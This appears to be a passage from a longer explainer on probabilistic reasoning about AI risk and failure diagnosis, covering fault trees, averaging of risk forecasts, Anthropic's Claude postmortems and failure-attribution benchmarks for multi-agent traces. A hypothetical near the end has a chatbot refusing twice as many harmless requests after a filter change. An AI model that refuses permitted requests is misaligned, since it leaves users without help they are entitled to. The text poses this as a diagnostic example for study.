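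A shared premise can narrow this range. If access had a probability of 0.5, and mistakes and attacks had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 given access, the two routes would have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 0.7, but the total risk could not exceed 0.5 because both routes require access. The range widens if she doesn't know how either command depends on access. If 0.4 and 0.3 were the marginal probabilities of the two commands, the risk could then be anything from 0 to 0.5.

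| Method | Risk to the records | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree, with the routes treated as independent | 0.32 | The probability of each route |
| Fault tree, corrected for shared access | 0.29 | The events the routes share, and independence between the rest |
| Bayesian network | 0.275 | How each further common cause affects both commands |
| Fréchet bounds | 0.20 to 0.35 | The probability of each route, and nothing about dependence |

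### Uncertainty about the figures

The safety lead may also be unsure of her inputs. Suppose an administrator can tell her whether the company normally gives its agents access. She would raise her probability of access to 0.9 if the answer is yes and lower it to 0.1 if it is no, and she thinks the two answers are equally likely. The average is still 0.5, so until she hears the answer, the risk to the records remains 0.29.

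The result would be different if the same answer also changed another probability. A company that grants access freely may also be lax about which agents it uses. Suppose the probability of a harmful command, given access, is 0.88 in the lax case and 0.28 in the strict one. The average probabilities of access and of a harmful command given access are still 0.5 and 0.58, but the risk is now the average of 0.9 × 0.88 and 0.1 × 0.28, which is 0.41.

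In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates tried to include uncertainty about the inputs in an estimate of AI catastrophe. The essay entered a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps together gave 18.7%.

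Bates then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why people see no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, and it then multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. A single very low answer makes the product very low, and high answers to the other steps can't offset it because no probability exceeds 1.

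The headline figure of about 1.6% is the *geometric mean* of these results. Calculating it means converting each probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplying the 5,000 odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the answer back into a probability. The ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, of the same results is about 9.7%.

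### Which average should a bettor use?

Commenters on the essay objected that someone deciding what to bet should use the arithmetic mean. One of them gave an example with two equally likely worlds, where an event has a 1% chance in one and a 49% chance in the other. The arithmetic mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%.

A bet pays someone £80 if the event happens and costs her £20 if it doesn't. If she could take it in 200 separate cases, about 100 would be in each world. The event would happen about once in the first hundred and 49 times in the second, so she would win 50 bets and lose 150. She would gain £4,000 and lose £3,000, an average profit of £5 a bet. If she had used a probability of 9%, she would have expected to lose £11 a bet and turned them all down.

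The two means differ because the arithmetic mean measures how often the event happens, whereas the geometric mean depends on the ratios between the odds. If the chance in the safer world were 0.01% instead of 1%, the event would happen about 49 times in 200 cases instead of 50, so the arithmetic mean would fall only from 25% to 24.5%. The geometric mean would fall from 9% to 1%.

Another commenter found a conflict within the essay's results. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk of catastrophe was above 35%. If that share is the probability that we live in such a world, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the risk (0.076 × 0.35), so the total can't be 1.6%.

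Bates, who only weakly preferred the geometric mean, replied that both means were just summaries. Respectable arguments support using the geometric mean to combine several forecasters' opinions, though forecasters dispute them. But it doesn't give the probability of an event in one person's own mixture of possible worlds. The objection is correct on that question, and the essay's simulation supports a figure of about 10% if its other assumptions hold.

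The most doubtful of these is that the answers to different steps are independent. The essay admits that its method is "incredibly brittle" if they aren't. Mixing answers from different people breaks any link between them, so the simulation includes few forecasters who are pessimistic, or optimistic, about everything. In the comments, Bates also multiplied each respondent's own six answers:

| | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
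|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed at random between respondents | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The arithmetic mean is 17.3% when each person's answers are kept together and 9.7% when answers from different people are mixed. The comparison is not exact because some answers were missing, but it suggests that mixing removed a good deal of dependence.

Bates's main claim, that the spread of risks matters more than any average, survives the objection about betting. In one of Bates's examples, a house buyer hears that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells her that houses wired by a man called Smith have a 50% chance, while the rest have about 1%. The 10% is a reasonable basis for pricing insurance until she learns more, but because the risks differ so much, it is worth finding out who did the wiring. The analogy is weaker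 for AI, because who wired the house is already settled. One commenter pointed out that a forecaster's high figure may partly reflect what she expects people to do, which they could still change.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability does not show how much evidence lies behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two other numbers. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between the two is ignorance.

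Lohn explains this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of only one star. The plausibility of rolling one is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might also have stars. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

The same probability can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. Lohn converts evidence into a probability by dividing the evidence for a claim by the total evidence for and against it. An expert who gives catastrophe a 25% probability might assign 0.25 to evidence for it, 0.75 to evidence against it and nothing to ignorance, or might assign 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second, even though the second case has almost no evidence for it.

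For the coding agent, the safety lead might divide up her evidence like this:

| Claim | For | Against | Unknown | Probability by Lohn's conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Mistake, given access | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Attack, given access | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

Lohn's brief combines experts' opinions about one claim but gives no rule for combining steps. The brief is based on Dempster-Shafer theory, in which beliefs pass through AND and OR gates just as probabilities do, and so do plausibilities, if the evidence for each claim is independent. The belief that the company will lose its records is then 0.40 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.85), or 0.13, and the plausibility is 0.60 × (1 − 0.30 × 0.35), or 0.54.

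This range is wider than the Fréchet range of 0.20 to 0.35 and has a different source. The Fréchet bounds treat each route's probability as known and the dependence between routes as unknown. Here the safety lead assumes that the routes are independent but doesn't know their probabilities.

However, the result depends on when the conversion to a single probability happens. Converting each claim first and then combining them gives 0.29, as before. Combining first and then converting gives 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.463), or 0.22. The company is the same in both calculations, so anyone who needs a probability for a bet or a budget has to justify the order of the steps.

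Combining experts raises a similar problem. Suppose two engineers each report 0.29 for a loss and 0.71 against, with no ignorance. The table shows the results of three methods that Lohn describes:

| Method | Belief | Plausibility | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.14 | 0.14 | Leaves out the conflicting part and scales up the rest |
| Yager's rule | 0.08 | 0.50 | Counts the conflicting part as ignorance |
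| Logarithmic pooling | 0.29 | 0.29 | Finds a compromise between opinions based on the same evidence |

Dempster's and Yager's rules are meant for experts with independent evidence. Under Dempster's rule, two reports of 29% combine to 14% because each is below the neutral starting point of 50% and so counts as evidence against a loss. But if 29% of similar companies lose their records every year, and both engineers are repeating that figure, neither has given a reason to lower it. Pooling would then be better, since their reports rest on the same evidence.

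Lohn concedes that the rules can give different and sometimes strange answers, and that experts may be worse at estimating belief and plausibility because they have had less practice. He is mainly interested in clearer communication, and advises that experts still be asked for probabilities, but also be asked separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. Two people who disagree about a probability may find that they agree about the evidence for catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it.

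How exact an answer the safety lead needs depends on what she has to decide. If losing the records would cost £100,000 and restricting the agent's access would cost £10,000, the restriction is worthwhile at any probability above 0.10. Every method applied to her two routes gives a higher risk than that, including the belief of 0.13. If the restriction would cost £25,000, the threshold is 0.25, which falls inside both the Fréchet range and the range from belief to plausibility. She should find out whether the agent has access at all before estimating how mistakes and attacks depend on each other. On the network's figures, the answer would change the risk from 0.275 to either 0 or 0.55.

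## How is a model failure with several causes diagnosed?

Suppose a company's chatbot starts giving bad answers. Only two faults can cause this failure, a corrupted document index and a mistake in the model's instructions, and either one is sure to cause it. The faults are independent, and each has a *prior probability* of 0.1, meaning its probability before the engineer learned of the failure.

The failure means that at least one fault is present, so she divides the probability of each remaining case by their total, 0.19.

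| | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both faults | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Only the index | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Only the instructions | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 |
| **Marginal probability of each fault** | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Each fault now has a probability of 0.53, but the probability that both are present is only 0.05. Multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.28, which is far too high because the faults are no longer independent once she knows about the failure.

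If she then confirms that the index is corrupted, the probability of a mistake in the instructions drops from 0.53 back to 0.1, an effect called explaining away. The failure was her only reason to suspect the instructions, and the corrupted index fully explains it. But the instructions still have a 10% chance of containing a mistake, and if they do, the chatbot will keep failing after she repairs the index.

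The results change if the faults are common. If each fault has a prior of 0.5, its probability after the failure is 0.67, and the probability that both are present is 0.33. Confirming the index fault lowers the probability of the other only to 0.5, so she has good reason to keep looking.

Suppose she notices a second symptom, links to documents that don't exist, which a corrupted index always produces and faulty instructions never do. She can then be certain that the index is corrupted. With priors of 0.5, the probability of faulty instructions falls from 0.67 to 0.5, while the probability of both faults rises from 0.33 to 0.5. With priors of 0.1, the probability of faulty instructions falls from 0.53 to 0.1, and that of both faults rises from 0.05 to 0.1. If she also found a symptom that only faulty instructions could produce, both faults would be certain, however low their priors.

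### When to expect several causes

A failure in a large system can be likely to have more than one cause, even if any two given faults seldom occur together, because there are many possible faults. If there are 20 independent faults, each with a prior of 0.1, a failure has a 69% chance of involving at least two of them, although the probability of any particular fault given the failure is only 0.11. An engineer who checked the faults one at a time and dismissed each as improbable would miss that more than one is probably present.

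Faults can also share a cause. Suppose two faults each have a prior probability of 0.1, but if one is present, the other has a probability of 0.5, perhaps because the same hurried release introduced both. After the failure, each fault has a probability of 0.67, and the probability that both are present is 0.33. Two independent faults with priors of 0.5 would give the same results.

Explaining away is also weaker when faults don't always cause the failure. If each of the two rare, independent faults causes it only half the time, confirming one lowers the probability of the other to 0.14 instead of 0.1. The failure is more likely with both faults than with one, so it is still slight evidence for the second.

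When a service has many users, their complaints may be about different failures. A confirmed bug makes other causes less likely only for the complaints it could have produced. Complaints that differ in symptoms, dates or affected products are therefore a reason to expect several causes.

### Three bugs in Claude in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users reported that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

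| Bug | Began | Models | Share of requests | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing: some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | From September 4 |
| Corruption: a wrong setting on servers using TPUs, Google's AI chips | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given | September 2 |
| Compiler: new code triggered a bug in the program that prepares Claude to run on TPUs | August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not given | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

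A bug that occurs in a small share of requests can still affect many users. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the routing bug was active had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. At the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of encountering the bug at least once. But the requests weren't independent, because after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

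The complaints pointed to no single cause because each bug produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but the company didn't immediately connect them to the change. Its standard tests had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

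The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next *token* (a word or part of a word) when it should always have chosen it. Engineers added a workaround. They later traced the problem to calculations that used different levels of numerical precision and so gave different results for which token was most probable. In August 2025 they deployed a fix and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause.

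However, the workaround had also been hiding a second fault. Claude used a faster, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and under some conditions the compiled version returned completely wrong results. The precision problem was real and explained the symptom that engineers had seen in December, so they had little reason to suspect another fault while the workaround hid the evidence of it.

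Fixing the precision problem first and removing the workaround later would have separated the two changes. It might not have revealed the bug in time, though, since Anthropic already tried changes on small groups and its tests weren't sensitive enough. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's evidence about the compiler bug is stronger for some models than for others. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and had user reports compatible with the bug on Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 after extensive investigation, but reversed the change there as a precaution. The claim that three bugs degraded Claude is therefore well supported, but not the claim that all three degraded Sonnet 4. If a reader gives the effects on Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 probabilities of 0.98,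 0.7 and 0.3, the probability that the compiler bug affected all three models is at most 0.3.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

A similar episode followed in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new round of complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses could make the program look frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
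- On March 26, it tried to make old sessions cheaper to resume by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model to keep its messages short, including a limit of 100 words on most final answers. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

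The first two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, but the dates separate the changes fairly well:

| Dates | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Less reasoning |
| March 26–April 6 | Less reasoning and the deletion bug |
| April 7–9 | The deletion bug |
| April 10–15 | None of the three |
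| April 16–19 | The length limit |

The length limit never overlapped with the others. A decline in quality between April 10 and 15 would need another explanation, although people who hadn't updated the program may still have had the deletion bug.

Two unrelated experiments hid that bug from Anthropic's engineers. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how messages were queued. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Failing to reproduce a bug is weak evidence that the bug doesn't exist if the test system differs from the one that failed.

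Anthropic investigated the length limit using *ablation*. Engineers removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and measured the effect of each removal on a broader set of tests than they had run before release. On one test, the length limit lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

That is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how many tests they ran and how much the scores vary by chance. The postmortem gives neither. If 20 tests each had a 5% chance of showing such a drop for one model by luck, at least one would do so 64% of the time. If the two models' chance errors were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance that any of the 20 tests showed a false drop for both. The agreement between the models therefore matters more than the 3%.

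The three causes again have different kinds of support. Anthropic had found in its own tests that medium reasoning gave slightly worse results, and had accepted the trade-off. It found the deletion bug in the code and knew how the bug made Claude forgetful. It only "believes" that the bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner than expected.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a possible cause that the postmortem leaves out. Reddit users said that Claude Code handed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected. The three confirmed changes reduce the need for this explanation but don't rule it out.

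InfoQ also reports an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (requests by Claude to run a command or use another program). She found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and did less research first. That much data can show convincingly that behaviour changed, but either the lower reasoning setting or the deletion bug could have caused the change. One user's successful workaround is weaker evidence that the length limit did harm, though InfoQ treats it as confirmation. The workaround countered five problems at once, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered.

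Different evidence separated the causes in the two episodes. In 2025, two of the bugs began within about a day of each other, so their start dates did little to distinguish them. But only the corruption bug was known to put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a short program reproduced the compiler bug on TPUs while giving correct results on ordinary processors. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google were not affected by either of those bugs, which is evidence against a cause shared by all the platforms, such as the model itself. In 2026, the symptoms were harder to tell apart, but the dates differed, the deletion bug occurred only after a session had been idle, and engineers could remove the length limit and test the result.

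### What removing one cause can show

Ablation and rollback (restoring an earlier version) both test a diagnosis by removing a suspected cause. The result can mislead when two causes interact. Suppose a model scores 80 on a test without changes A and B, and 70 with both. The effect of removing one change depends on how they combine:

| | Both changes | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
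| The harms add up | 70 | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| Either is enough | 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Both are needed | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

If changes A and B are each enough to cause the failure, removing only one won't fix it, so each looks harmless when tested alone. An engineer who removes A, sees no improvement and puts it back before trying B will miss both causes. She should leave A out while she tests B.

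If a model's score drops only when two lines are both in its instructions, removing either one restores the score, and an engineer who tries only one may conclude that it was the only cause. Anthropic says that the length limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the instructions. Its ablation therefore measured the effect of that line given the rest of the text, and the same line might do less harm in other instructions. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten lines have 45 pairs and 1,024 possible combinations.

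Repairing several faults at once restores service quickly but makes the diagnosis harder. In 2025, Anthropic removed the corrupting setting on September 2 and began to repair the routing on September 4. If Sonnet 4 users were happier by the end of that week, the improvement alone wouldn't show how much each repair had contributed, though that was a reasonable tradeoff for ending the trouble sooner.

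Language models also give different answers to the same question, so one success after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that developers may not know whether a failure came from a real defect, a chance choice of words, the agent's environment or some interaction of these. If an agent fails 30% of the time, it has a 17% chance of passing five trials in a row after a useless repair. It takes nine successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

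### Model-based diagnosis

In 1987, Raymond Reiter, and separately Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams, described a general method for finding several faults in a system. The method starts with a description of what each component does when it works. If the system's behaviour contradicts that description, the components involved can't all be working, and they form a *conflict*. A *diagnosis* is a set of faulty components that includes at least one from every conflict and has no unnecessary members.

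For example, suppose a chatbot has one router and two servers, X and Y. A request sent through the router to X fails, and so does one sent through it to Y. The first failure means that the router or X is faulty, and the second means that the router or Y is. The two diagnoses are that the router is faulty or that both servers are.

De Kleer and Williams ranked such diagnoses by probability. Suppose the router has a 0.005 prior probability of being faulty and each server has 0.1, and that all three are independent. If any fault makes a request fail, the possible explanations have these prior probabilities:

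- The router is faulty, whatever the state of the servers: 0.005
- The router works and both servers are faulty: 0.995 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00995

Given the two failures, the probability that the router is faulty is 0.33, and the probability that both servers are faulty is 0.67. Two faults can be a more probable explanation than one if the single fault is rare enough.

The method also helps to choose the next test. De Kleer and Williams measured uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when only one diagnosis remains and highest when all are equally probable. They chose the test that would leave the lowest entropy on average. Here the entropy starts at 0.92 bits. Checking server X would reduce it to an average of 0.19, because the router must be at fault if X works and probably isn't if X is broken. Checking the router would reduce it to zero. Sending another request through the router to X would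 not reduce it, since the request would fail under either diagnosis.

Nobody can write down the correct output for every step an AI agent might take, whereas an engineer can describe exactly what a router should do. AgentScope, the system presented in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a language model to check looser rules, such as whether each action fits the purpose the agent has just stated. It collects every apparent violation with its evidence before choosing one as the root cause. These checks are less reliable than those for a circuit because the model may misjudge whether an agent broke a rule.

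### Finding the decisive error in an agent's work

An agent's run leaves a *trace*, a record of its reasoning, its actions and their results. A trace can be very long, so researchers use language models to search it for the cause of a failure. Most of this work follows *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. For each run, a method must identify the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

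*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that included *Demon Slayer*. Another agent made the decisive error at step 16, when it overlooked that entry, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best method in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Results have since improved. DeFA maps how each step uses earlier ones, then traces how possible errors spread. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLocate, which has several evaluators check a judge's initial answer and uses their comments to train the judge.

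| Source | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, using a 2025 prompt | Who&When | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Deng and colleagues, using DeFA | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, using DeFA | Longest Who&When runs (33–130 steps) | Not given | 17.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, using DeFA | Who&When Pro, text only | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Xia and colleagues | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 69% | 38% |
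| Bi and colleagues | Who&When, automatically generated systems | Not given | 25–78% |
| Bi and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built systems | Not given | 22–34% |

The first four rows use the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, so the rise from 17.9% to 52.7% comes from the method. The other rows use different models and runs and aren't directly comparable. Xia and colleagues' percentages are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests the test set is so small that one run changes the score by more than two points.

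The 80.3% also needs to be interpreted with some care. Who&When Pro inserts errors into runs deliberately, so the cause of a failure is usually known, which isn't guaranteed for real failures. Accuracy is still very low on the longest runs, where people most need help.

Judges also tend to blame the agent that first makes a problem visible. Xia and colleagues found that judges often wrongly blamed agents that check answers or retrieve information, although these agents were also among those most often at fault. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and blame too early a step. Bi and colleagues observe that Who&When typically marks the first potential mistake, but a capable agent may correct that mistake before it does any harm.

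### Methods that allow several errors

*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) treats each type of error as a separate hypothesis. For example, it checks whether the trace supports the claim that some agent departed from the task's requirements, and answers yes, no or unclear. For each yes, a second step identifies the agents responsible, so the final diagnosis can contain several errors.

VerifyMAS scores poorly when it has to identify both the agent and its type of error. On a benchmark called Aegis-Bench, VerifyMAS with GPT-4.1 scored 49.5 for naming agents, 28.0 for naming types of error and 7.6 for matching the two. These are *F1* scores, which fall when a method misses real errors or reports false ones, and a perfect score is 100. Training a smaller model for the task raised the best matching score to 12.2.

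Testing hypotheses separately can also lead an investigator to accept two errors that could each explain the same passage in a trace, because neither test uses the other's result. Explaining away, which means lowering the probability of one error because the other already accounts for the passage, requires considering both together.

In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) use links between errors. They first look for types of error that tend to come before others and make them more likely. They then test some of these links by repairing the earlier error in a trace and letting a model continue from there. If the later error tends to disappear, they keep the link. One confirmed link runs from formatting errors to later mistakes in handling context.

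When a judge finds one error, EDGE prompts it to look for others that often follow. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this raised the F1 score for identifying types of error from 33.5 to 42.1 on one set of traces, but the combined score for type and location was still only 15.3. The repair tests are also limited because they keep the results of all tool calls fixed and rely on language models to decide whether an error is gone.

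Human experts disagree about these errors too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another would accept writing code first.

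In et al. conclude that language models seemed bad at this task mainly because benchmarks allowed only one answer. When they instead compared rankings of steps by number of votes, models did much better than chance. But that is an easier test, and DeFA's results show that better methods can greatly improve accuracy even on a benchmark with one answer. The experts' disagreement also doesn't prove that the failures had several causes, since some experts may have been stricter or missed things.

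### What a single cause leaves out

The definition of a decisive error has the same weakness as removing causes one at a time. If either of two errors is enough to make a run fail, correcting only one doesn't prevent the failure, so neither is decisive and the method has no right answer to find. If the run fails only when both errors occur, correcting either one prevents the failure. Under the definition, only the earlier error is then decisive, and the later one remains to be found in the next run.

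*DCFA* (2026) recognises that errors can jointly cause a failure. If no single correction prevents the failure, it names the one that reduces it most. This works when the errors' harms add up, but if either error alone is enough to cause the failure, correcting just one doesn't reduce it, and the rule can't choose between them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) still looks for one decisive step.

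A single answer also hides uncertainty. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the original Who&When method names one agent and one step instead of assigning a probability to each candidate. An engineer therefore can't tell how much less likely the second candidate was than the first, or how much confirming one error should lower her suspicion of another.

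It is still practical to look for one error first, because an engineer can run the agent again after each repair. Even an incomplete diagnosis of this kind can help. When Deng and colleagues used DeFA's results to improve the written guidance for agents that edit spreadsheets, the agents' accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the existing method of analysing failures.

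The more often errors occur together, the more often the single-cause assumption is wrong. With two independent faults, it is wrong for about one failure in twenty if both are rare, and about one in three if each is present half the time. Researchers can't easily measure how often errors occur together in real agents, because most collections of failed runs record only one root error per run, as Hou and colleagues point out.

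## Which competing explanation should rank first?

People who investigate a failure often list possible explanations and rank them. The ranking can go wrong before anyone estimates a probability, because some explanations may be special cases of others.

Suppose a company's chatbot starts refusing twice as many harmless requests as before, and an engineer writes down two explanations. The first is that a colleague retrained the safety filter (A). The second is that a colleague retrained the filter and also made the model's instructions stricter (A and B). The conjunction rule implies that no evidence could make the second more probable than the first, so the two aren't rivals. But the engineer probably means by the first explanation that *only* the filter changed. That claim, "A without B", competes with "A and B" because they can't both be true.

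### Replacing nested explanations with rivals

Before she looks at the refusals, the engineer gives A a probability of 0.2. She thinks that if someone retrained the filter, there is a 0.25 chance that they changed the instructions too. Refusals would double with probability 0.9 after both changes, and with probability 0.4 after a change to the filter alone. The probability of the evidence given an explanation is called the explanation's *likelihood*. She multiplies it by the prior:

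| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| A without B | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.060 |
| A, with or without B | 0.20 | 0.525 | 0.105 |

The 0.525 is an average of the other two likelihoods, weighted by the probability of B given A (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4). The *posterior* probabilities (the probabilities after the evidence) are proportional to the figures in the last column.

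The evidence is more probable under "A and B" (0.9) than under A (0.525), but "A and B" has only 43% of A's posterior probability. The ranking therefore depends on the measure used and the explanations compared. "A and B" ranks first by likelihood. A ranks first by posterior probability on the original list, but only because it includes both "A and B" and "A without B". Of those two, which are mutually exclusive, "A without B" is more probable, by 4 to 3.

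The evidence favoured "A and B" over "A without B" by 0.9 to 0.4, but the engineer had started with odds of 3 to 1 against "A and B". If she had initially thought there was more than a 31% chance that a change to the filter would come with a change to the instructions, "A and B" would have ranked above "A without B".

### The most probable cause and the most probable account

Even a list of proper rivals can be ranked in two ways. Suppose another failure has four candidate causes, and only three complete explanations remain. (A complete explanation states which causes were present and which were absent.)

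| Complete explanation | Probability |
|---|---|
| C alone | 0.35 |
| A with B | 0.33 |
| A with D | 0.32 |

A is the most probable single cause, at 0.65, followed by C at 0.35, B at 0.33 and D at 0.32. However, the most probable complete explanation is "C alone", which ranks first only because the probability of A is split between two other explanations.

Which cause to fix first depends on how the causes combine. If A and its partner cause the failure only when both are present, removing A will end the failure with probability 0.65, which is higher than for any other single repair. But if A, B and D are each enough to cause the failure, A's partner would still cause it after A was removed. The only single repair that could work would then be removing C, with probability 0.35.

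In a report, the engineer can write that A probably contributed. She should not write that C was the only cause, because that is probably false even though it ranks first among the complete explanations. That ranking is useful when a choice succeeds only if the whole explanation is right. For example, if she wants to reproduce the failure in a test system and each attempt takes a day, she should try C alone first, although that attempt will probably fail.

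Bayesian network researchers have names for two versions of this problem. According to *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014), the *most probable explanation* (MPE) assigns a value to every unobserved variable, while *maximum a posteriori assignment* (MAP) assigns values only to the variables someone has chosen to ask about. The terms are easy to mix up because *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013) uses "MAP" to mean MPE.

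An engineer usually wants to know which components are broken. According to *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (2011), the MPE does not usually contain the most probable combination of working and broken parts. Suppose a server is healthy with probability 0.6, divided equally among three traffic patterns, and broken with probability 0.4 under a single pattern. The MPE will include a broken server, because that combination has probability 0.4 and each healthy one has only 0.2, although the server is probably healthy. The MAP for the server alone gives the right answer, but MAP is much harder to compute in large networks.

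MAP explanations can still include too much. *Most Relevant Explanation* (2012) calls them "overspecified" because they state whether every chosen cause was present, even if some of those causes have little to do with the evidence. Methods that consider only single causes include too little. One compromise is to find several of the most probable complete explanations and then remove unimportant details one at a time. Removing a detail can never lower an explanation's probability, so the hard part is deciding when to stop.

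### Popper on content

If probability were all that mattered, an investigator would keep removing details from her explanation until only "something changed" was left. That is more probable than any account of what changed, but it doesn't help someone who has to repair a chatbot.

In *Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper argues that the more a statement asserts, the less probable it is. Because scientists want theories with high content, he concludes that "a high probability cannot be one of the aims of science". His example is a forecast that it will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday, which gives more information than either half alone but is less probable.

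Popper valued bold theories because they rule out more and so are easier to refute. That is good advice for choosing what to test, but he did not mean that anyone should believe a theory because it is improbable. For example, the explanation "both the filter and the instructions changed" predicts two entries in the change log, so the engineer can reject it if either is missing.

Ranking explanations by content is a poor way to choose what to bet on or which repair to pay for, because those choices depend on how likely the explanation is to be true. Content can't be the only standard for choosing what to test either. Adding that the colleague had toast for breakfast would increase the content of any explanation without making it more worth testing.

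### Lipton on understanding

Peter Lipton defended a different standard in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (2000). He distinguished the *likeliest* explanation, which is the most probable, from the *loveliest*, which would provide the most understanding if true. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormative power" is very likely but not at all lovely. A lovely explanation might cover many kinds of observation, predict them precisely, describe a mechanism or connect facts that seemed unrelated.

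Lipton claims that scientists use loveliness as a *guide* to likeliness. This is more ambitious than claiming that they infer the likeliest explanation, which explains little about how they work, just as "great chefs prepare the tastiest meals" explains little about cooking. He argues for his claim by pointing out that hypotheses which describe a mechanism or fit many observations accurately also tend to be better supported.

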